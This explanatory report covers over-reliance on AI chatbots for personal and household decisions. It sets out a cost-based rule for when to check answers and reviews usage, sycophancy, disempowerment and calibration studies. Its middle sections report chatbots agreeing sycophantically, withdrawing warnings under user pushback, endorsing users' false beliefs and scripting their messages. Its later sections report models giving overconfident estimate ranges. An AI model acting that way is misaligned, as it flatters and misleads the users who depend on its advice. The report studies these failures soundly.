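# Relying on AI chatbots for plans and decisions: over-reliance, action bias and checking

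## Terms and a simple model of when to check an answer

Over-reliance on an AI chatbot means following its answer when the answer is wrong. A chatbot here is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, built on a large language model. People ask chatbots what to do next, what something will cost and what the law allows, and many act on the reply without checking it. Researchers studied similar behaviour in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots appeared, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

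Suppose a homeowner uploads a builder's quote of £9,000 for a new bathroom and asks a chatbot whether the quote is fair and whether to sign. The reply may contain a fact, such as how many days the customer has to cancel the contract, which the homeowner can check in the text of the law. It may also contain a number, such as a typical price of £8,500 for the work. That price has no single right value, since it varies with the town, the year and the tiles, but two more quotes would show whether it is roughly right. The reply will probably also contain a recommendation to sign, negotiate or wait. This is harder to check because it depends on things the homeowner knows and the chatbot may not, such as how badly the old shower leaks, and even a year later nobody may be able to tell whether signing was the best choice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that most studies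 of trust explain how people come to trust algorithms, and few explain how to judge whether a particular recommendation deserves trust.

A chatbot may also treat the same evidence differently when the user wants advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models business data that showed a correlation but did not establish causation. The models pointed this out in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice. All the scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the size of the drop may be different for decisions about a bathroom. Still, a homeowner who asks only "should I sign?" may miss a doubt that the chatbot would have raised if asked "what does this quote show?"

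### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. It builds a reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the question and the reply so far. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes its replies more helpful and agreeable. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, but Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne note in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that they still give some wrong answers.

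Fluency is weak evidence of accuracy because nearly every page of a model's training text is an example of grammatical, assured prose, while very few pages give, for example, the current price of tiling a bathroom in Leeds. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as true content, and that users can mistake polish for reliability. Prices and laws also change. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model that repeats whatever most of its training text states about a fact. After the fact changes, such a model answers wrongly until statements of the new value outnumber statements of the old one.

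### Reliance and calibration

Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answer or adopting it as one's own. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, so a homeowner in a hurry may sign a contract because of an answer he half doubts. Under-reliance is the opposite error to over-reliance. A homeowner under-relies if he dismisses a correct warning about the contract because "these things make stuff up".

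Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated system's output without verifying it independently. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts support, can be another. Okumura, summarising earlier work, attributes sycophancy partly to the ratings used in training, because people tend to score answers that match their expectations above accurate ones. A homeowner who writes "I really like this builder" has therefore given the chatbot a hint about which answer they would like.

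Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a chatbot says it is "90% sure" of each of a hundred answers and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that confidence level. If only sixty are correct, it is overconfident.

### Action bias and omission bias in people

Action bias is a tendency to act, or to recommend acting, when waiting or doing nothing would be at least as good. The best-known study of it, *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007), examined penalty kicks from top football leagues and championships. Three judges watched recordings and noted where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6.3% of the 286 usable kicks. They saved 33.3% of the kicks when they stayed, compared with 14.2% when they jumped left and 12.6% when they jumped right.

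Bar-Eli and colleagues explained the pattern with norm theory, the idea that a bad outcome feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour. Goalkeepers normally jump, so one who stands still and concedes a goal looks as if he didn't try. The researchers also questioned 32 professional goalkeepers, and 25 regarded jumping as more normal than staying in the centre. Only 15 of the 32 gave answers that let the researchers compare regret, and 11 of those said they would feel worse about conceding after staying than after jumping.

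The save rates are weaker evidence than they look. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 18 kicks, and ten of those happened to go there, compared with 28.7% of all kicks. With the usual mix of directions, the study's success rates imply that staying would stop about 17% of kicks, against 12% for jumping left and 11% for jumping right. Bar-Eli and colleagues also acknowledged that kickers would aim for the corners if goalkeepers always stayed. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) made this its main criticism. It treated the penalty as a game between two players, added 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga, and found that goalkeepers' choices were close to optimal. Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, also concluded that frequent jumping is no sign of bias. FORRT's public catalogue of replications, in its entry *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, classes their result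 as "statistically successful but flawed". Action bias remains a useful name for a possible error, but the goalkeepers may not have been making it. Whether chatbot advice leans towards action is a separate question with its own evidence.

Omission bias is the opposite tendency, to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students about a tennis player, John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. Depending on the version of the story, John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing when the opponent orders the dressing himself. John wants the same result and the opponent falls ill in every version, yet 37 of the 57 students (65%) judged the silence less immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police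 or keeps quiet, and 68% judged keeping quiet less bad.

The bias also appears when nobody intends harm. In a later experiment, Spranca and colleagues described an infection with a 20% risk of brain damage if left alone and a treatment with a 15% risk of the same damage. Most participants preferred the treatment, but 13% of the comparisons favoured doing nothing. With the risks swapped, only 2% favoured the more dangerous treatment. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports a stronger effect for vaccines and describes an experiment in which people imagined a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. Those who were reluctant to vaccinate would accept, on average, only about 5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine.

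This evidence has held up better than the goalkeeper evidence. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated one of the 1991 experiments with 313 participants and a plan registered in advance, and again found that people judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions. However, participants expected more regret after inaction. People therefore have no fixed leaning towards acting or waiting, and norm theory suggests that much depends on which seems normal in the situation.

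### Measuring how far advice moves people

Experiments on advice usually ask for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The standard measure of what happened in between is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the homeowner first guesses that a new bathroom should cost £7,000. The chatbot estimates £8,500, and the homeowner settles on £8,000. The weight of advice is (8,000 − 7,000) / (8,500 − 7,000), or about 0.67, which means he moved two thirds of the way from his first guess to the chatbot's estimate. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it in full. A negative weight means he moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means he moved past it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. When the two are close, a small change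 in the final answer can change the weight a lot.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI suggestions, gives a weight of 0.5 as a rough benchmark for rational use of advice that is well meant and independent of the first estimate. The reason is that averaging two equally good guesses tends to cancel some of the error in each. When one source is better, it deserves more weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the formula w = r / (1 + r), where w is the weight on the advice and r is how precise the person thinks the adviser is relative to himself. By that formula, the homeowner's weight of 0.67 means he treated the chatbot's figure as twice as precise as his own.

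A high weight of advice shows that a person relied on the advice, which may have been the right choice. It shows over-reliance only if the advice was wrong, so experimenters often plant errors in it.

### The checking rule

Checking means testing an answer against something independent of it before acting. It takes time and sometimes money, so a user needs some way of deciding when it is worth the trouble. Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

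- p, the chance that the answer is wrong on a point that matters
- L, the loss from acting on the error
- d, the chance that a check catches the error
- c, the cost of the check

A user who acts without checking loses p × L on average. A user who checks first pays c for certain, and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which costs p × (1 − d) × L on average. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves p × d × L − c. Checking therefore pays when

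p × d × L > c

Suppose the chatbot calls the builder's quote fair, but there is a one in ten chance that the chatbot is wrong and the homeowner will overpay by £2,000. A second builder's quote would expose the problem eight times in ten. The expected saving from checking is then p × d × L = 0.1 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £160. If the phone calls and the visit take £40 worth of his time, checking leaves him £120 better off on average.

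Now suppose he asks how many tubes of sealant to buy. The chance of error may be higher, say 0.2, and measuring the bath would catch nine errors in ten. But a mistake costs only £5 for another trip to the shop, so the check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × £5, or 90 pence. If measuring takes ten minutes that he values at £2, he should buy the sealant without measuring.

He will then sometimes buy the wrong amount, and each time he will have over-relied by the definition above, even though his decision not to check was sound. A single case of over-reliance therefore does not prove that the user was careless. Checking everything is also impractical. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. At ten minutes a check, twenty answers would take more than three hours.

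Even when an answer is worth checking, asking a chatbot can still save effort. Suppose researching a question from scratch takes effort R, checking the chatbot's answer takes effort c, and the chatbot is right with probability a. Asking, checking, and researching only after a failed check then takes c + (1 − a) × R on average, which is less than R whenever c is less than a × R. This follows from a model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, which assumes that the check catches every error. For example, looking up a section of a statute that the chatbot has named is usually much quicker than finding the right section unaided.

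### Complications in practice

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for chains of AI programs that pass work to one another. Its rule also includes the chance that a step fails for reasons the check does not address, and checking becomes less useful as that chance grows. For the homeowner, confirming the price of tiles does little good if the chatbot has misread the contract.

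The value of d depends on whether the check can fail for the same reason as the answer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a checker that errs 2% of the time in ordinary cases but up to 100% of the time when a shared fault affects both it and the original answer. At 100%, the check catches none of the errors that the fault produces. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" carries this risk if its price information is old, whereas a second builder works from different information. Whether a source is an AI or a web search is a poor guide to its independence, though. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not.

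p rises quickly as a plan gains steps. If each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole plan has only a 59% chance of being right. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often users should confirm an AI system's work on multi-step tasks. In its model, users should check nearly every step once the reliability of each step falls to 70% or below.

The homeowner can also decline to sign, an option the simple rule leaves out. Suppose letting the offer lapse would cost him £150 in delay and inconvenience. Signing unchecked carries an expected loss of £200 (0.1 × £2,000), so declining is better. With a perfect check, he would sign safely nine times in ten and decline the tenth time, for an average loss of £15 plus the cost of the check. The check is therefore worth at most £135 (£150 − £15), compared with £200 under the simple rule. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough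 to Act On?* (2026) proves the general result that, when declining beats acting unchecked, a perfect check is worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance that the answer is right times the cost of declining. If the check costs more than that, it is better to decline without checking.

### When the user misjudges the chance of error

To use the rule, the user has to estimate p. Suppose the chatbot's reply sounds so confident that the homeowner puts the chance of error at one in a hundred, when it is really one in ten. He values the second quote at £16 and skips it because it would cost £40. He has applied the rule correctly, but his low estimate of p leaves him £120 worse off on average. A well-calibrated statement of confidence from the chatbot would have helped, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models cannot express their uncertainty reliably. A user who puts p too high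 makes unnecessary checks or rejects good answers.

Some evidence suggests that people set p by habit. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on exactly half of them, and let them look things up elsewhere. Whether participants checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer in front of them. Some checked regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The questions were trivia and each paid ten pence, so an error lost them very little and skipping the check could have been reasonable. But the low stakes do not explain why participants differed so much, since they all faced the same stakes.

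In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of chatbot users said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% output for work. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check. Even if the figures are accurate, checking facts more often than numbers fits the rule only if the facts are more likely to be wrong, do more harm when they are, or are easier to check.

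## What people ask chatbots to decide

Outsiders can rarely see private conversations with chatbots, so most of the evidence on what people ask comes from the companies that store them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, written by economists at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They excluded business accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

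Software removed names and other personal details from the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then assigned each message to a category, using the ten messages before it as context. No person read the messages. To test this classifier, the researchers compared its choices with those made by people on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

### How much of ChatGPT use is asking for advice

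The classifier labelled 49% of messages "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing". A "doing" message requests a product, such as an email or code, and an "expressing" message requests nothing. "Asking" covers any request for information or advice that would help the user be better informed or make better decisions. The classifier's instructions give as examples both a question about which president followed Lincoln and one about choosing a health plan, so many of the 49% had no decision behind them. The "asking" share had reached 51.6% by late June 2025, when consumers were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day.

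When Chatterji and colleagues sorted the messages by topic, about 29% fell under "practical guidance", which differs from plain information because the answer depends on the user. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan for a particular runner is practical guidance. Advice on whether a homeowner should sign a building contract would also be guidance. However, 36% of the practical guidance was tutoring or teaching, and another 30% of it, or 8.5% of all messages, was general how-to advice. The researchers also matched messages to a US government list of work activities, and 8.5% fell under making decisions and solving problems. The share of messages in which somebody is deciding something is therefore probably well below 49%.

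Most of the growth in messages has been outside work. Messages unrelated to work rose from 238 million a day in June 2024 to 1.9 billion a day in June 2025, and from 53% to 73% of the total. Work messages more than tripled over the same year. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to changing habits among existing users. The shift matters for checking because a colleague or manager often reviews work before anyone acts on it, whereas a homeowner asking about his own bathroom may be the only person who sees the answer.

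The study also measures satisfaction by the tone of the user's next message. By July 2025 satisfied reactions were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones, and "asking" messages did better than the other two types. But users usually reply before they act on the advice, for example by signing a contract or taking a pill, so their reactions rarely reflect how the decision turned out.

### Personal guidance from Claude

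Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a much narrower definition. It counts only conversations in which users ask what they should do in their own personal lives, typically with a question that starts "Should I…?", and leaves out requests for facts or general opinions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Its classifier labeled about 38,000 of these, or 6%, as personal guidance.

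Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The rest concerned law, parenting, personal development, ethics and spirituality. Some questions were high-stakes, such as those about medication doses, infant care, credit card debt and immigration routes. Anthropic says that in such cases Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends a human adviser.

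That recommendation is of little use to some people who receive it. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, though it does not say how many. Under the checking rule, these users face a large loss L if the answer is wrong, and the cost c of the most obvious check is too high for them. They need a check with a lower c, such as reading the official guidance on a visa themselves.

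In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned that they had also sought help from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. This is the study's closest measure of checking, but it is a rough one, because users might not mention a doctor they had already spoken to, or might mention one they had seen months earlier about something else. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

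The 6% figure also comes from Claude alone. Software development appears in roughly 40% of conversations in another large sample of Claude use, while computer programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. People who mainly want code will ask for less personal guidance, so the share of such requests could well be higher on ChatGPT. Relationship questions seem to be a small part of the use of both products. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

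### When the chatbot agrees too readily

Anthropic also measured sycophancy in the guidance conversations. A second classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Sycophantic responses include agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side, or that resigning tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

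By this measure, 9% of guidance conversations contained sycophancy. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of guidance conversations, but at these rates they would account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. Anthropic thinks that Claude gives in under pressure because its training rewards helpfulness and empathy. That is plausible, but the comparison alone does not establish it, since people may push back most on subjects where it is already hard to give a neutral answer. Whatever the cause, if a homeowner objects to a chatbot's warning about a builder and the chatbot then withdraws it, the new answer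 is poor evidence that the builder is reliable, because the homeowner may not have given the chatbot any new information.

The rates describe Claude models in use in early 2026. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship dilemmas and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other domains. Other parts of the training had changed too, so the dilemmas may not explain all of the improvement. In both the survey of conversations and this test, one Claude model graded another, and people checked only a small subset.

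A chatbot with a low sycophancy rate can still give bad advice, because it can be frank but wrong about the law or the price of tiles.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

A more serious worry is that a chatbot might lead people to hold false beliefs, or to form opinions and take actions that do not fit their own values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call this disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* and looked for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, were at Anthropic.

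They divide disempowerment into three kinds. Suppose the homeowner has signed, the work is late, and he complains to a chatbot about the builder:

- Reality distortion would occur if the chatbot confirmed, on his word alone, that the builder was deliberately cheating him, and he came to believe it.
- Value judgement distortion would occur if he let the chatbot decide whether the builder was a bad person, or whether he ought to care more about the principle than about getting a working shower.
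- Action distortion would occur if he had the chatbot write an angry message and sent it, although it was not what he would have wanted to say.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where none of this could arise, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. A severe rating for action requires a user who hands over many decisions in several parts of life, while a user who regularly asks "what should I do" about significant but isolated matters would rate as moderate. The approximate rates were:

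| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots are used so widely that they still add up. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. A chart Anthropic published with its summary of the study shows lower rates of about 3% for legal and government matters and 1.2% for business and finance. The homeowner's question about a quote is therefore fairly low-risk by this measure, which does not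 assess whether the price was right.

The model's ratings are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within one level. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

Action distortion most often took the form of complete scripting, in which Claude supplied a message or plan that the user could use unchanged. Summaries of the conversations describe people who asked "what should I say" across 50 to 100 exchanges and received the exact wording of romantic messages, including emojis, along with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Many replied "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next message. Personal relationships were the most frequent subject, followed by careers, and financial matters were also common. Users mostly asked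 for this help and seldom objected to it. Similarly, in cases of reality distortion, Claude more often endorsed a user's existing belief than invented a new one.

### Why the study separates potential from actual harm

A transcript can show that somebody asked Claude to write a message to their sister, but it seldom shows whether the message expressed what they really felt. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured mainly the potential for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that make distortion more likely. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for harm, but no harm follows if the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a person who lets a chatbot draft a difficult message may be delighted with it a year later.

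The researchers counted actual distortion only when the conversation itself contained signs of it, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% (about 720) and for action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). That is about one for every ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one for every fifty with the same potential for action distortion.

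The true figures are probably higher. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, and a user who sends a message and regrets it has little reason to return to the same conversation to say so. People with a false belief may never recognise it. In the cases of actual reality distortion, most users kept their false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The method may also explain why the researchers detected no value judgement distortion, because someone whose values have shifted may not notice.

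The rate of potential harm includes many people who came to no harm, while the rate of actual harm misses people who were harmed but never came back to complain. Neither rate estimates over-reliance as a whole, because a person who follows a wrong answer about a tax deadline would usually not be counted in either.

### High ratings and later regret

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

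Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Some of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. They wrote things like "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". However, users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to give high ratings.

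The researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same users over time, so the data do not establish that people like the advice, follow it and then change their minds. They also identified actual action distortion partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are to be expected. The safer conclusion is that developers can learn little from a thumbs up about how the advice turned out.

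That could matter for training, since developers use people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 invented prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not make such replies much more or less common, so the scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for them, but did not correct for it either.

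Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### People underestimate how often they ask for a verdict

Companies that study chatbot use usually cannot ask users what they thought they were doing. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 52 Americans who agreed to let software analyse their ChatGPT or Claude histories. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. A Gemini model labelled each message, and the researchers received the labels without the text.

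They were interested in personal questions with no agreed right answer, and in whether people used the chatbot as an "oracle" that supplies the verdict or as an aid to their own thinking. They distinguished four tasks, each of which a user can approach in either way:

| Task | Oracle request | Request for help with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Is my sister annoyed with me?" | "What else could her text mean?" |
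| Judging right and wrong | "Was I unfair to the builder?" | "How might each of us see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I sign?" | "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | "Write her an apology." | "Make my apology warmer." |

Participants ranked the ways they used chatbots before seeing any results, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. They had left out an oracle use or ranked it near the bottom in 49% of the cases where it was among their three most common uses, compared with 19% for other uses. Asking the chatbot to make a decision ranked third in participants' reports but first in their actual use.

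Some of this mismatch may come from the wording. The survey used plain descriptions such as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and many people would rather see themselves in the second. The labels are also uncertain, as the Gemini model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on only 72% to 74% of a test set. But 92% of participants accepted the analysis of their own messages as accurate, and 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like. Nineteen said they intended to use it less as an oracle, but the study did not track whether they did.

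The habit seems to be growing among these users. The odds that a participant's personal question would be an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. Oracle requests stayed roughly level as a share of all their messages, partly because people asked for fewer ghost-written personal messages. But participants sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled. These were keen users, because the researchers accepted only people who regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot and had held more than 50 conversations. In the older and much larger WildChat collection, Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in the overall share of oracle requests between April 2023 and May 2024.

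A separate experiment suggests that people treat a chatbot differently from a person. Cheng and colleagues asked 520 participants to discuss a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as either AI or human. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to partners labelled AI and 11.1% of messages to partners labelled human. The partner was always an AI model, but under the human label it imitated a person and so gave different replies, which may explain part of the difference.

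Like the company studies, this one recorded what people asked, not what they did with the answer. A person who asks "should I sign?" may read the reply, disagree and get three more quotes.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys can ask people directly about their reliance on AI, including people whose conversations researchers never see. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that around half of AI users trusted the information they received to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did about two thirds of frequent users. Just over one in ten said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice, one in six for financial advice and one in five for medical advice. It is not clear whether these are shares of AI users or of all adults, and "relying" may mean anything from reading an AI answer first to acting on that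 answer alone. Which? also tested the tools' accuracy and found repeated errors.

Medical advice comes up at a similar rate in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. ABC News reports from the survey that 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and that 20% of chatbot users had used one for medical advice. However, Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) presents the results as shares of all US adults. On that basis, about two in five chatbot users would have used one for medical advice.

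Young people report asking for advice even more often. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and the UK to almost 40% in Brazil.

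The 68% is a share of the people surveyed, while the 6% is the share of Claude conversations that sought personal guidance, so the two figures can differ widely without conflicting. A student who asks for homework help every day and once asks whether to change course would count towards the survey figure, but only one of her many conversations would count towards the Claude figure. "Advice" in the survey may also include the how-to questions that Anthropic left out.

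The oracle study also gives a reason to doubt survey answers about checking, such as those in *Verification Without Distrust*. When describing their own recent behaviour, most of the oracle study's participants could not say which kind of request they made most often. People probably misremember checking even more easily, since they may count a quick glance at a link as a check and forget the times they didn't check at all.

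## How accurate chatbots are on costs, estimates and calculations

The chance of error, p in the checking rule, depends on the kind of number a user asks for. Nobody knows exactly how much water a homeowner's new shower will use over ten years, so the main danger is that the chatbot presents a rough guess as precise. If the homeowner asks what a new bathroom costs, the chatbot may not have local builders' current prices. If he pastes in a list of prices and asks for the total with VAT, the answer follows from the list and the tax rules, so an error means the chatbot misread a price, chose the wrong rule or added incorrectly.

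### Estimating an unknown quantity

Fermi questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania. A person who roughly knows the size of a penny and of the state can get close. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) turned 1,000 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, into a test called FermiEval. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten, which for the pennies is 10¹³, or ten trillion.

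The researchers asked each model for a range between two powers of ten that it was, for example, 99% confident contained the truth. For the pennies question, "10¹² to 10¹⁴" would be right. A well-calibrated model's 99% ranges should contain the truth for about 99 in every 100 questions. Even a model that knows very little can achieve this by giving very wide ranges.

On average, the 99% confidence ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time, instead of 99%. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when the researchers requested 90% confidence, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each attempt by a model covers only some of the possibilities and so neglects the extremes. That would explain why requesting more confidence barely changes the results, but they present it as an assumption.

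### Correcting ranges that are too narrow

If a model's ranges are too narrow in a consistent way, somebody who knows how narrow they usually are can widen them. Epstein and colleagues did this with a statistical method called conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Collect some practice questions with known answers and ask the model for a range on each.
2. Score each range by how far the truth lies outside it. If the truth lies inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end, or zero if the truth is exactly at one end.
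3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position k, where k is the target confidence times (n + 1), rounded up, and n is the number of practice questions. Call this score q.
4. For every new question, lower the bottom of the model's range by q and raise the top by q.

Suppose there are nine practice questions and the target is 80%. FermiEval measures distances in powers of ten, so a range of 10³ to 10⁵ scores 1 if the truth is 10⁶ and −1 if it is 10⁴. Suppose the nine sorted scores are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The model's ranges contained the truth in the five cases where the score is zero or less. The position to pick is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth score is 2, so q is 2. When the model next answers "between 1,000 and 100,000", the corrected range runs from 10 to 10 million.

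The corrected range reflects the chatbot's uncertainty more accurately, but it may be too wide to help with a decision. The correction removes false precision without adding knowledge about the quantity being estimated. In FermiEval, the corrected 99% ranges contained the true answer close to 99% of the time. The correction also cut the average penalty by 54% under a scoring rule that penalizes both wide ranges and misses, so by that measure the gain in accuracy outweighed the extra width.

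The method works only if the new questions resemble the practice questions, and it guarantees the success rate across many questions, not for any particular one. A 99% target also requires at least 99 practice questions, because with fewer, the position in step 3 falls outside the list. A company that builds a cost-estimating tool could collect that many finished jobs, but a homeowner with one bathroom job could not.

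Adding the same amount to every range also makes little sense when the quantities differ greatly. A £500 correction would be enormous for a tap but trivial for a roof. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing each error by the width of the model's own range, so that wider ranges receive proportionately larger corrections.

### Newer models and other kinds of question

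The three main models in FermiEval were small and cheap, and companies have since released much better ones, but several of these newer models are still overconfident. Hobor and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about populations, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models' 95% ranges contained the true answer between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

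Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the best single estimates, which were typically off by between 16% and 24%. That is close enough for many household decisions, but a homeowner who relied on the stated range would often have had no warning of an error that size. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently improve the estimates. In a small follow-up, web search made the estimates worse overall and more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error. Hobor and colleagues had chosen statistics that no source publishes in exactly the form requested, so the models may have found figures that looked relevant but measured something slightly different. Web search should work better for published prices.

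*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well eleven models forecast quantities, such as the year's shortfall in the supply of silver. The 1,000 questions were about figures that news articles reported between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before answering. For each question, the models gave a range that was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company, so models released since the study may come closer to 90%.

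Most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but most contained it less than 65% of the time when it exceeded 100,000. The ranges also contained the true value about 86% of the time when the model searched once, and about 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more on harder questions. If so, a long list of searches above an answer may mean the question was hard, although a user could easily take it as a sign of thoroughness.

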